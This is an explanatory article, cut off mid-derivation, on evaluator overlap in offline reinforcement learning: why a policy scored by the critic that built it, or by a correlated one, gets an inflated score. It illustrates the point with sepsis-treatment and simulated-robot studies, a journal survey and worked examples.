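# Evaluator overlap in policy improvement: why a policy should not be scored by the critic that built it

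## How critics build policies and how policies are scored

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each choice affects the situation in which the next is made. It produces a policy, a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Most current methods build the policy with the help of a critic, a learned function that estimates the long-run reward of taking a particular action. When a finished policy can't be tried out, researchers often score it by the values a critic assigns to its actions. If that critic was also used to build the policy, or is closely related to the one that was, the score depends on how the policy was built. This dependence is evaluator overlap, and it tends to make the score too high.

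### States, actions and returns

Treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is one example. Clinicians give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, and adjust the doses as the patient changes. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a decision problem by dividing each intensive-care stay into four-hour steps. The state $s$ summarizes the record at the start of a step in twenty numbers, including heart rate, blood pressure, lactate and the fluid received so far. The action $a$ is the pair of doses for the next four hours. Each dose has five levels (zero, plus four bands that split the non-zero doses in the records into quarters), which makes 25 possible actions. The reward $r$ is +1 at the last step if the patient survives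 the hospital stay, −1 at the last step if the patient dies, and zero at every other step.

The discounted return adds up the rewards of a whole stay, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Pei and colleagues use 0.99. A patient who survives after ten decisions therefore has a return of $0.99^9$, about 0.91, and one who survives after forty has a return of about 0.68. The value of a policy $\pi$ is the return it earns on average:

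$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big]$$

The average runs over the patients who arrive and over everything that may happen to them while $\pi$ chooses the doses. A finer-grained quantity attaches a value to a single action:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from the next step on. Averaging $Q^{\pi}$ over the states in which patients start, with $\pi$ choosing the first action, gives $J(\pi)$ (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*).

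Nobody knows the true $Q^{\pi}$ for a real intensive-care unit. A critic is an estimate of it fitted to data, usually written $\hat Q(s,a)$. The hat distinguishes the estimate from $Q^{\pi}$ and $J(\pi)$, which are facts about what would happen to patients.

### Learning from a fixed log

In textbook reinforcement learning, the algorithm tries actions, observes the results and adjusts. This is harmless in a video game, but Jiang and Xie point out that it can do serious damage when the environment includes patients or students, because an algorithm that has learned little will try bad decisions too. They also note that accurate simulators of human beings are hard to come by. Offline reinforcement learning runs no further trials and learns from logged data, a fixed record of states, actions and rewards produced by an earlier policy, called the behaviour policy. In the sepsis case, the behaviour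 policy is the practice of the clinicians who treated the patients, and the training log holds 39,425 four-hour steps from 4,043 patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records.

Each row of such a log records what happened after the treatment the patient received, but not what would have happened under any of the other 24 treatments. If a patient got fluids without a vasopressor and died, no entry shows whether the vasopressor would have helped, and offline learning adds no new entries. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with online learning, where a policy that takes an overrated action generates new data that can correct the critic.

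How does anyone fit a critic to such a log? A standard method is fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which estimates the value of one fixed policy. It rests on a simple identity: the value of an action equals the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next. For every logged step, consisting of a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, the method computes a target from the previous version of the critic,

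$$y=r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\hat Q_{k-1}(s',a'),$$

and then fits the new version $\hat Q_k$ by ordinary regression, minimising the squared gap between $\hat Q_k(s,a)$ and $y$ across the log. At the last step of a stay there is no next state, so the target is just the reward. Starting from a critic that is zero everywhere, the first round pulls the values of final steps towards +1 or −1, the second carries those outcomes back by four hours, and later rounds carry them back further. Jiang and Xie give the reason that this settles down. The true $Q^{\pi}$ is the only function that satisfies the identity exactly, and every exact round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. Rounds on a finite log are never quite exact.

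The next action used in a critic's target determines which policy's return it estimates. FQE uses the actions of the policy under evaluation, so it estimates that policy's value. SARSA uses the next action recorded in the log, so it estimates the behaviour policy's value. Q-learning uses the highest-valued next action and aims to estimate the value of the best possible policy. All three kinds of critic, among others, are used to build policies.

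The regression has targets only for the state-action pairs in the log. The fitted network still returns 25 values for every state, and Pei and colleagues say explicitly that the values are extrapolations for treatments clinicians rarely gave in comparable states. The log averages almost 1,600 steps per action, but a state has twenty measurements, and few clinicians will give the strongest vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure is normal. The network's value for that combination comes from patients with low pressure who got the dose and patients with normal pressure who got a different treatment. That value may be right, but the log has no row to check it against.

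The target for a logged step includes $\hat Q_{k-1}(s',a')$ for the actions that $\pi$ would take next, whether or not anyone ever took them, so an error in those values can spread to earlier steps, as Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) note in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*. Support therefore matters. It is the set of actions that the log, or some reference policy, makes reasonably likely in a given state, and for these actions a critic has data to rely on.

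### Four ways a critic improves a policy

The most direct use of a critic is to take its highest-valued action in every state:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a}\hat Q(s,a)$$

This is the critic-greedy policy. In the sepsis problem, it computes 25 values and gives the pair of doses with the largest value. The justification is that if $\hat Q$ were exactly $Q^{\pi}$ for some existing policy, the greedy choice would do at least as well as that policy from every state. But the rule doesn't account for how often each pair appears in the log, so it may choose one that clinicians almost never gave.

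A gentler approach starts from a reference policy, usually an imitation of the behaviour policy, and shifts its probabilities towards actions with high values:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\hat Q(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

*Value-Guidance MeanFlow for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this formula as the exact solution to the problem of maximizing the critic's average value minus a penalty for distance from the reference policy. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Suppose the reference policy gives dose A with probability 0.8 and dose B with probability 0.2, and the critic values them at 0.5 and 0.7. The probability of dose B rises only to 0.23 at $\beta=1$, but to 0.65 at $\beta=0.1$. An action with zero probability under the reference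 policy stays at zero, however high its value. In practice, many methods get a similar effect through imitation, training the policy to copy logged actions with exponentially more weight on those that the critic rates above the state's average.

When actions are continuous, such as an infusion rate or the torque on a robot's joint, no list of candidates exists to compare. The critic's slope can serve instead:

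$$a\leftarrow a+\eta\,\nabla_a\hat Q(s,a)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a\hat Q$ points in the direction that raises the critic's value fastest, and $\eta$ sets the step length. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, apply the step when the policy acts, with the critic frozen, which takes one extra line of code. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, set $\eta$ to $\sigma^2/\beta$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a Gaussian policy. This choice connects the gradient step to the exponential formula above, because reweighting a Gaussian by $\exp(\hat Q/\beta)$ moves its mean by exactly this step if $\hat Q$ is treated as linear near the mean. Other methods use the gradient during training. TD3+BC, which Choi and colleagues take as their base, trains the policy to raise the critic's value while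 penalising squared distance from the logged actions.

Best-of-N selection leaves the reference policy alone and puts the critic at the end of the process. A proposer $q$ samples $N$ candidate actions, and the critic's highest-valued candidate wins:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a\in\{a_1,\dots,a_N\}}\hat Q(s,a),\qquad a_i\sim q(\cdot\mid s)$$

Lin and colleagues train the proposer only to imitate logged actions. Pei and colleagues do the same with a language model, draw eight candidates, and favour those on which two halves of the critic agree. The critic has no influence when there is only one candidate, and its influence grows with the number of candidates, $N$. For example, if the proposer samples an action 10% of the time and the critic ranks that action first, the policy chooses it 57% of the time with eight candidates, because $1-0.9^8\approx 0.57$. As $N$ grows, the policy approaches always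 choosing the critic's top-ranked action among those the proposer can produce.

A method is critic-aware if it lets a critic's values influence which actions the policy takes. These four rules, often in combination, cover much of the field. Park and colleagues used different rules to train policies from the same critics, and found that the choice of rule often affected performance more than how they had trained the critic.

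### Three ways to score a policy

The simplest way to score a policy is a rollout, which means running the policy in a simulator or in the world and adding up the reward it receives. As the number of runs grows, the average total approaches $J(\pi)$, and no critic is involved in the measurement. Hossain and colleagues, who work with simulated walking robots, ran 25 episodes for each combination of method, robot task and goal, 3,900 in all. Rollouts are usually not an option for patients. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, a study of blood pressure during surgery, had no simulated environment to run its policy in, so it used the hospital's past records.

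Working from records means off-policy evaluation, the estimation of a policy's return from data that another policy produced. One form of it averages a critic's values over logged states:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat Q\big(s_i,\pi(s_i)\big)$$

The score is the average, over $n$ logged states, of the critic's value for the action that the new policy would take. If the policy is random, the average also weights each action by its probability under the policy. The meaning of the score depends on which states are used. Pei and colleagues use only each patient's first state, which matches the definition of $J(\pi)$. Hossain and colleagues use every state in the log for a diagnostic that they keep apart from their main results. Their score describes how things would go if the new policy took over from the old one at a random moment. Where each decision stands alone, as in the choice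 of an advertisement, the critic reduces to a model of the immediate reward, and researchers call the score the direct method.

Importance weighting uses recorded outcomes in place of a critic's values. If the new policy would give the logged dose with probability 0.6 and the clinicians gave it with probability 0.3, that step gets a weight of 2, and the weights for all steps in a stay are multiplied together. Patients whose treatment was close to what the new policy would choose therefore dominate the average. The method needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, either recorded or estimated. Over long stays, the products can become so uneven that a few patients determine the result. A doubly robust estimate starts from a critic's estimate and corrects it with importance-weighted errors on logged outcomes.

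The critic average is the only one of the three that an offline researcher can nearly always compute, because it needs no simulator and no record of each logged action's probability. *Beyond IPS* (2026), which studies advertising systems that pass each request through several stages, uses it because the logs lack those probabilities. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) chooses FQE because it is simple and scalable, while the alternatives require either a learned model of how the environment changes or importance corrections for continuous actions.

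The direct method also has low variance, according to both *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) and *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026). It averages smooth fitted values, whereas importance weighting averages raw outcomes with uneven weights. Pei and colleagues used 500 held-out patients to score a policy that picks doses at random. The critic average had a 95% interval from 0.38 to 0.41, while the doubly robust estimate had one from −2.00 to 0.84. Both intervals hold the fitted critic fixed, so the narrow one reflects variation among patients but not error in the critic.

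Scoring a policy with an existing critic takes one evaluation per logged state. Fitting a new critic for each policy, as FQE does, takes much more computation. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a study of healthcare settings, reports that FQE requires far more computation than importance weighting, and more than learning the policy in the first place. Pei and colleagues trained three evaluation networks for every policy they compared. Reusing an existing critic avoids this extra training, but in most projects that critic is the one that built the policy.

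## What counts as evaluator overlap

Overlap is plainest when one critic does both jobs, but two critics in separate files can also make the same mistakes. What matters is how their errors are related. Let $\hat Q_c$ be the construction critic, which helps to choose, steer or select the policy, and let $\hat Q_e$ be the scoring critic. Then

$$\pi=F(\hat Q_c,\,W),\qquad \hat J(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat Q_e\big(s_i,\pi(s_i)\big),$$

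where $W$ stands for everything else that goes into the policy, such as a reference policy. Each critic's error is the gap between its value for an action and the true value under the finished policy:

$$\varepsilon_c(s,a)=\hat Q_c(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a),\qquad \varepsilon_e(s,a)=\hat Q_e(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Evaluator overlap is statistical dependence between $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_e$. It matters because $F$ favours actions that $\hat Q_c$ rates highly, which it tends to overrate. If the two errors are positively correlated, $\hat Q_e$ overrates the same actions and the score is too high.

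A critic's errors vary between training runs, since the log could have held other patients and the network could have started from other weights. They also vary between actions in the same state, and the definition of overlap must cover both kinds of variation. Suppose two critics learn from separate, unlimited samples, but both use a model too simple for the problem. Rerunning the training would change neither critic, so there is no variation across runs to correlate, even though both critics overrate exactly the same actions.

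Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a study of models that grade text, let errors vary over the candidate responses to one prompt. In the simplest version of their model, grader $j$ has the error $e_j=c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all graders and $u_j$ is its own. For two critics of this kind, the correlation between the errors is

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(u)}.$$

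If the common part of the error has a standard deviation of 0.03 and each critic's own part has one of 0.04, $\rho$ is 0.36. With normally distributed errors, when the construction critic overrates an action by 0.10, the scoring critic overrates it by 0.036 on average. The average would be 0.10 if the same critic were used for both, and zero if the errors were independent. An error that is the same for every action in a state makes the score wrong but can't change which action ranks highest.

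The critics' values alone are not enough to calculate $\rho$. If both critics value a dose at 0.7, its true value may be 0.7, or it may be 0.5 with both critics overrating it by 0.2. Afrin and Shihab prove that adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every grader's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Agreement between critics therefore doesn't prove that their errors are independent.

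### Degrees of overlap

In practice, researchers have to judge overlap from how the two critics were built. Overlap is most extreme when a single critic fills both roles, as when a developer builds a sepsis policy that chooses the actions a critic values most, then reports the average of those values as the policy's score. In that case, $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_e$ are identical.

A slightly weaker form of overlap arises when the developer trains a second network of the same kind on the same data with a new random seed. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) splits a critic's error into a mean bias, the average error over many training runs, and a fluctuation that depends on the initial weights and the sampling of batches. A new seed changes only the fluctuation. *CARE-VI* (2026) attributes the bias to finite data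 and the limits of the function being fitted. For example, if only three patients in a certain condition received a large dose of vasopressor and all three happened to survive, every critic trained on that log learns from the same three successes, whatever its seed.

Training the two critics on separate splits of the dataset breaks this link, because a lucky run of patients in one half doesn't make a lucky run in the other more likely. The critics still share a model family and any gaps in the records. If clinicians gave vasopressors to patients who looked worse at the bedside in ways the twenty recorded measurements miss, the drug will look too harmful in both halves. Splitting also leaves less data for each step. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, say the most thorough version needs four samples: one to train the model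 behind the policy, one to optimize the policy, one to train the evaluation model and one to evaluate the policy.

Using separate datasets reduces overlap further. A scorer fitted to another hospital's records isn't affected by the first hospital's recording habits or local customs, though it will share any bias common to both, such as a tendency to give vasopressors to the sickest patients. It may also be less accurate for the first hospital's patients. Moving to a new site does not by itself remove overlap. Pei and colleagues reused their language model at a second site and refitted the numerical components there. Any two critics fitted to that site's records would have those records in common.

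Scoring a policy with a different kind of evidence, such as a rollout or importance weighting, gives the least overlap. Doubly robust estimates have an intermediate amount because they still rest partly on a critic. The main result of Pei and colleagues, an estimated gain of 0.214 over the clinicians, is a doubly robust estimate.

This order is only a guide, because each step removes one source of shared error and the sources differ in size. When the log is small and the network is flexible, most of the shared error may come from chance patterns in the data, and splitting the log removes much of it, but splitting changes almost nothing when the log is huge and the model is crude.

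### A frozen actor and two critics

Hossain and colleagues use the term "evaluator overlap", and their work on simulated robots gives a clear example of how to avoid it. They consider an organization that changes its objective after training and approving a policy, but can't retrain the policy, perhaps because it has lost access to the data or because any change would require a new approval. They call this fixed policy the frozen actor, and in their experiments it has learned to imitate logged actions. The new objective is a set of three weights on the robot's forward speed, a penalty for its movements and a bonus for staying upright. For example, a goal that emphasizes speed has the weights 1, 0.1 and 0.1.

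They steer the frozen actor $\pi_\theta$ by multiplying it with a second distribution $\rho$, the deployment prior, which favours actions suited to the new goal $g$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s,g)\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(a\mid s)^{\alpha}\,\rho(a\mid s,g)^{1-\alpha}$$

At $\alpha=1$ the actor is unchanged, and lower values give the prior more weight. If both distributions are Gaussian with equal variance, $\alpha=0.5$ puts the new mean action halfway between the means of the two distributions.

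The prior is either a network trained separately from the actor to imitate logged actions, with more weight on those that suit the goal, or a distribution computed directly from a deployment critic $Q_g$. In the second case $\rho(a\mid s,g)\propto\exp(Q_g(s,a)/\tau)$, and a lower temperature $\tau$ concentrates the prior on the actions the critic scores highest. For scoring, Hossain and colleagues train another critic, $Q_g^{\text{eval}}$, by fitted Q evaluation on the same logged data. They use a random seed and data split independent of the trained prior, and describe this critic as "never consulted during policy construction". They score a few comparisons with the original deployment critic instead, and label these as diagnostics.

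The critic-based prior has overlap if its critic also scores the policy. Suppose $Q_g$ overrates an action by 0.2 and $\tau$ is 0.1. This error multiplies the action's weight by $e^{2}$, about 7.4, in the prior and by about 2.7 in the final policy at $\alpha=0.5$. When the same critic scores the policy, it adds the same 0.2 every time the policy takes the action. The trained prior contains no critic, so an error in $Q_g^{\text{eval}}$ can't make the policy more likely to take an overrated action. Hossain and colleagues call construction and evaluation fully separated in this case. No critic is shared, but the prior and the scorer are trained on the same log, so a quirk in the data could affect both.

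The scorer is less clearly separate from one of Hossain and colleagues' comparison methods, which moves the frozen actor's action up a critic's slope. They store the critic for this step in a file named "eval_critic.pt". Their list of saved networks for the harder tasks includes an evaluation critic and networks for two other baselines, but no separate critic for the gradient step. This suggests that the scorer and the gradient critic are the same network, in which case the scorer helped build this baseline. But Hossain and colleagues never say so, and they describe the training of the two critics slightly differently. The scorer's targets use next actions sampled from a Gaussian policy, while the gradient critic's targets use the actor's average action.

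The main results don't depend on the answer, because they come from rollouts. The returns reported for the gradient method also come from rollouts. The method beat the frozen actor in 3 of 12 combinations of task and goal, and fell more than 100 points below it in 7.

### Leakage, wrong rewards and compounding errors

Test-data leakage occurs when cases meant for evaluation have also influenced training. The usual remedy, setting some cases aside, works for a prediction model because each new case comes with its true outcome. But a policy may choose a treatment that the new patient never received, and then a critic has to supply the value. If the construction critic scores its own policy on 500 patients outside its training data, the states are new, but $\varepsilon_e$ is the same function as $\varepsilon_c$, so the overlap is complete even though there is no leakage.

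Evaluator overlap can also occur without a critic. For each way of combining the actor with the prior, Hossain and colleagues plot the setting with the highest rollout return. They use the same 25 episodes to choose the setting and to report its return, so the reported return is likely to be a little high.

A wrong reward definition is also a separate problem from evaluator overlap. The sepsis reward is +1 for a patient who leaves hospital alive, even if the patient dies a month later or needs dialysis for life. If a critic estimated this reward without error, there would be no overlap, but its policy could still be bad. Rollouts wouldn't expose the problem, because they add up the same reward.

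The closest relative of overlap is overestimation inside training. Many offline algorithms alternate between fitting a critic to the current policy and improving the policy against that critic, using the same log each time and starting each new critic from the last one. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) describes what then goes wrong as "iterative error exploitation". Let $\varepsilon_\beta(s,a)$ be the error that the log causes in a single step of the critic's target. If this error is roughly the same for every policy, the critic's value works out as

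$$\hat Q^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{t}\varepsilon_\beta(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

The errors act as an extra reward that exists only in the critic. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 at every step adds up to 1 over a very long run. Each new policy gets better at collecting this false reward, which draws it away from the logged actions and toward actions where the errors are likely to be larger.

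The study tested this on a simulated running robot, using policies saved at different points in training. It compared the critic's values for 1,000 state-action pairs with the returns from three rollouts at each. The training critic overestimated the returns. Critics trained from scratch on a separate sample did not have the same upward bias, although their squared error also tended to grow as the policy moved away from the behaviour policy.

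Compounding and overlap both come from reusing errors, but compounding harms the policy, while overlap distorts its score. An algorithm that improves the policy only once avoids compounding, but it still has overlap if the same critic scores the result. Training over many rounds may badly damage a policy, but a rollout will measure that damage without overlap.

### Twin critics and selected checkpoints

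Many algorithms train two critics side by side, and it is tempting to treat one of them as held out. TD3, the algorithm introduced in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), does this to curb overestimation. It trains both critics towards the same target,

$$y=r+\gamma\min\big(\hat Q_1(s',a'),\,\hat Q_2(s',a')\big),$$

using slowly updated copies of the two critics on the right-hand side. The policy then follows the slope of $\hat Q_1$ only. Could $\hat Q_2$ score it? No, because $\hat Q_2$ helped to set the targets that shaped $\hat Q_1$, and both learned from the same data. Even for an earlier design in which each critic had its own target, the paper calls the critics "not entirely independent".

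*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that when critics share a target, they end up with the same errors, and their disagreement reflects only what is left of their different initial weights. When each critic computes its own targets, it instead carries its own errors back from later steps to earlier ones. Algorithms often subtract the critics' disagreement from the estimate as a safety margin, but in 221 of 1,000 simulation runs with shared targets, this made an estimate more optimistic. A twin critic is therefore less independent than a network retrained from a new seed would be.

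Evaluator overlap can occur even with a cloned policy, which is trained to imitate logged actions without a critic. Suppose a developer saves twenty checkpoints during training, keeps the one with the highest rating from the scorer and reports that rating. The scorer is then a construction critic, because the developer used it to select the policy. If the twenty policies are equally good and the scorer's errors about them are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.02, the reported rating will be about 0.037 too high on average. Checkpoints from one run resemble one another, so the inflation will usually be smaller. It is also far more limited than when a critic is used to choose among all actions in every state, but a separate scorer should still produce the final figure.

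The appendix by Hossain and colleagues seems to contain a case of this. One of their rules for setting $\alpha$ picks the value with the best validation result, and the reported test results come from the off-policy scorer. If the validation results also came from that scorer, as seems likely, its scores influenced which policy was chosen.

### How common overlap is

The best count comes from outside reinforcement learning. Bastani and colleagues searched *Management Science*, a leading journal of quantitative business research, for papers that estimate a model from data, use it to optimize a decision such as a price or a treatment, and report the resulting gain. A keyword search for 2015 to 2024 returned 875 results. GPT-5.2, a language model, screened the titles and abstracts and kept 111. The authors read those in full and found that 55 qualified.

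Of the 55 papers, 53 used what Bastani and colleagues call model-based evaluation, in which a fitted model predicts the outcomes of decisions that nobody took. This is the same idea as scoring a policy by a critic's average. In 35 of the 53, exactly the same model produced and scored the policy. The other 18 generally re-estimated the parameters, but all kept the same model family.

Most of the papers gave no justification for this. The table shows the justifications the others gave and how papers split their data. A paper can count in more than one row.

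| Defence or use of split data | Papers | Share of the 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts accurately | 25 | 47% |
| The results are stable, for example across subsamples | 19 | 36% |
| The model's predictions are well calibrated | 7 | 13% |
| Held-out data tests the prediction model, but not the policy | 11 | 21% |
| The policy learns online, from part of the evaluation model's data | 8 | 15% |
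| Separate data trains an evaluation model | 4 | 8% |

Only the four papers in the last row scored the policy with a model trained on data set aside for that purpose. The eleven that tested their prediction model on held-out data still reported the training model's estimate of the policy's gain. Bastani and colleagues argue that none of these defences rules out a false gain, because a model can be accurate on past decisions and wrong about the ones an optimizer selects. Five other papers tried to correct for the problem, three through robust optimization and two by adjusting the estimates. Nine reported confidence intervals for the gain, but none of the intervals accounted for the policy having been optimized.

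The surveyed papers came from one journal and were screened for abstracts that report an improvement, so 53 out of 55 is not an estimate for research in general. The problem also occurs outside complex machine learning. Thirty-five of the 53 papers used simple statistical models such as linear or logistic regression, and only five used machine learning. Sixteen were about healthcare.

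## Why the critic's preferred policy gets the critic's highest score

When one critic scores a whole set of policies, anyone can name the winner before looking at the data. It is the critic-greedy policy, and the proof is one line long:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat Q\big(s_i,\pi(s_i)\big)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_a\hat Q(s_i,a)=\hat J(\pi_{\text{greedy}})$$

A policy affects each term of its score only through the action it picks, and the greedy policy picks the action that maximizes that term, so no other policy can have a larger total. This also holds for random policies, because each of their terms is a weighted average of the critic's values, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

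The proof doesn't use the true values, so it holds for an excellent critic, a badly trained one or a network with random weights. The inequality also holds for new patients, because it holds in every state separately. The proof does require scoring every policy with the same critic on the same states. It therefore doesn't cover fitted Q evaluation, which trains a new critic for each policy, although the new critic may share errors with the old one.

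Hossain and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that when they score policies with the original deployment critic, the methods that maximize that critic get the highest return "by construction". The greedy policy's actions had an average value of 0.0330 under this critic, against 0.0127 for the logged actions. Even the lowest-valued greedy action, at 0.0297, came close to the highest-valued logged action, at 0.0305. But the frozen actor, which had learned to imitate the log, gave 99.86% of the greedy policy's actions a probability below 0.001, so the high average comes almost entirely from actions that the actor would hardly ever take.

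Such a score does show that the optimization worked, which helps with debugging. If a greedy policy scored below any other policy under its own critic, the code would contain a bug. But a greedy policy built on a critic with random weights would also pass this test, so passing it is no evidence that the policy would do well in the world.

### A worked example

Suppose there are three states and three actions. Each state is a single decision, so an action's true value doesn't depend on later choices. The logged policy always takes action A.

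| State | True values of A, B, C | Critic's values of A, B, C | Logged policy | Greedy policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4, 2 | 5, 4, 7 | A | C |
| 2 | 6, 5, 3 | 5, 7, 4 | A | B |
| 3 | 4, 5, 1 | 4, 5, 6 | A | C |
| Average score from the critic | | | 4.67 | 6.67 |
| Average true value | | | 5.00 | 2.67 |

The critic scores the greedy policy 2.00 higher than the logged policy, but the greedy policy's true value is 2.33 lower. Of the 27 policies that assign one action to each state, the greedy policy has the highest score, yet only the policy that always takes C has a lower true value.

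The score would be right if the critic were accurate, but developers check its accuracy on logged actions, because those have recorded outcomes. On the logged actions in the example, the critic is right in two states and 1 too low in the third, an average absolute error of 0.33. On the greedy policy's actions, its average error is 4.00. Developers can't calculate this second error from the log, which has no cases of action C in states 1 and 3 or of action B in state 2.

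Bastani and colleagues show that regularization, the usual guard against overfitting, can bias estimates. It pulls them towards zero where data are scarce. This bias can be small on past decisions but large on the decisions of a new policy.

Something similar seems to have happened to the simulated robots. Hossain and colleagues report that the critic guiding their gradient method has a residual error of only 2.6% to 4.0% of its typical value. The error was lowest on a one-legged hopping robot, but with the goal that emphasizes speed, the method's best return on that robot was 36.5, about as bad as using the prior without the actor. Their explanation is that the critic is reliable near the logged actions, but its slope can point away from them, and the robot's run then ends early.

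### Stronger steering always raises the score

Many methods are less extreme than the greedy policy. With $\pi_0$ as the reference policy and $\eta=1/\beta$ as the strength of the steering, the exponential formula becomes

$$\pi_\eta(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta\hat Q(s,a)}}{Z_\eta(s)},\qquad Z_\eta(s)=\sum_{a}\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta\hat Q(s,a)}.$$

What happens to the score as $\eta$ grows? The derivative of $\log Z_\eta$ is the critic's average value under $\pi_\eta$, written $\mathbb{E}_\eta[\hat Q]$. Taking the logarithm of the formula and differentiating therefore gives

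$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\log\pi_\eta(a\mid s)=\hat Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_\eta[\hat Q].$$

In other words, actions with above-average values gain probability and the rest lose it. The average value then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\mathbb{E}_\eta[\hat Q]=\sum_a\pi_\eta(a\mid s)\big(\hat Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_\eta[\hat Q]\big)\hat Q(s,a)=\mathrm{Var}_\eta(\hat Q)\;\ge\;0.$$

A variance is never negative, so stronger steering can't lower the score. The score stays level only if the critic gives the same value to every action the policy might take. *BRAT* (2026) applies this identity to language models and integrates it to show that the total rise in the score equals the variance integrated from no steering to full steering. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy also grows, at the rate $\eta\,\mathrm{Var}_\eta(\hat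 Q)$.

The proof for the greedy policy has a counterpart for the steered policy, which maximizes the expected score minus the divergence penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)/\eta$. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that any other policy $\mu$ falls short of this maximum by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\eta)/\eta$. So although the penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference, no other policy at the same divergence can have a higher expected score.

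The true value of the policy follows a different rule. Repeating the calculation with the true values $Q$ of single decisions gives

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\mathbb{E}_\eta[Q]=\mathrm{Cov}_\eta(Q,\hat Q).$$

When the covariance is negative, the policy gets worse as its score rises. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) has a version for a steering step of any size, in which the change in true reward equals the covariance between true reward and the weight that steering gives each output.

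State 1 of the example illustrates both rules. The reference policy takes A with probability 0.8, and B and C with probability 0.1 each. Without steering, the score in this state is 5.10 and the true value is 4.60. At $\eta=1$, the probability of C rises to 0.47 and the score rises to 5.91, but the true value drops to 3.57. At $\eta=2$, the probability of C is 0.87, the score is 6.74, and the true value is 2.39.

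Other ways of steering with the critic also tend to raise its score. In best-of-N selection, adding candidates to a pool can't lower the highest critic value in it. A small enough step along the critic's gradient raises the critic's value, but a large step can overshoot.

One result from Hossain and colleagues appears to be an exception. Their policy with a critic-based prior averaged 0.0122 under the deployment critic, slightly less than the frozen actor's 0.0131. The likely reason is that their formula also raises the actor's probabilities to a power below 1, which flattens them. At a power of 0.5, an action that was 81 times less likely than another becomes only 9 times less likely. The critic's values for the selected actions span less than 0.07, so even at the lowest temperature they tried, the critic would change the odds between two such actions by a factor of 1.4 at most. The flattening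 therefore probably lowered the score more than the critic's influence raised it. Consistent with this, actions to which the actor gave a probability below 5% made up 12% of the actor's selections but 35% of those made by the policy with the critic-based prior.

Dong and colleagues bound how far a critic's errors can shift the policy. If no error exceeds $\varepsilon$, the total variation distance between the policy steered by the critic and the one steered by the true values is at most $\tfrac12(e^{2\eta\varepsilon}-1)$. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two policies assign to any set of actions. For errors of up to 0.1, the bound is 0.11 at $\eta=1$ and 0.86 at $\eta=5$. The bound is a loose worst case, but in their experiments with a simulated robot arm, two methods with a fixed steering strength fell from a success rate above 80% to almost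 zero, while a version with a cap on the divergence remained stable. The training loss also exploded in the failed runs, so numerical instability may partly explain the drop.

### The winner's curse

In the worked example, the critic was badly wrong about action C. But a score can be too high even if the critic is right on average about every action. Suppose a state has $k$ actions with the same true value $q$, and the critic's errors are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The critic's value for action $i$ is then $q+\sigma z_i$, where $z_i$ is a standard normal number. The greedy policy takes the action with the largest $z_i$. All $k$ numbers lie below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^k$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\varphi$ its density, so the expected excess is

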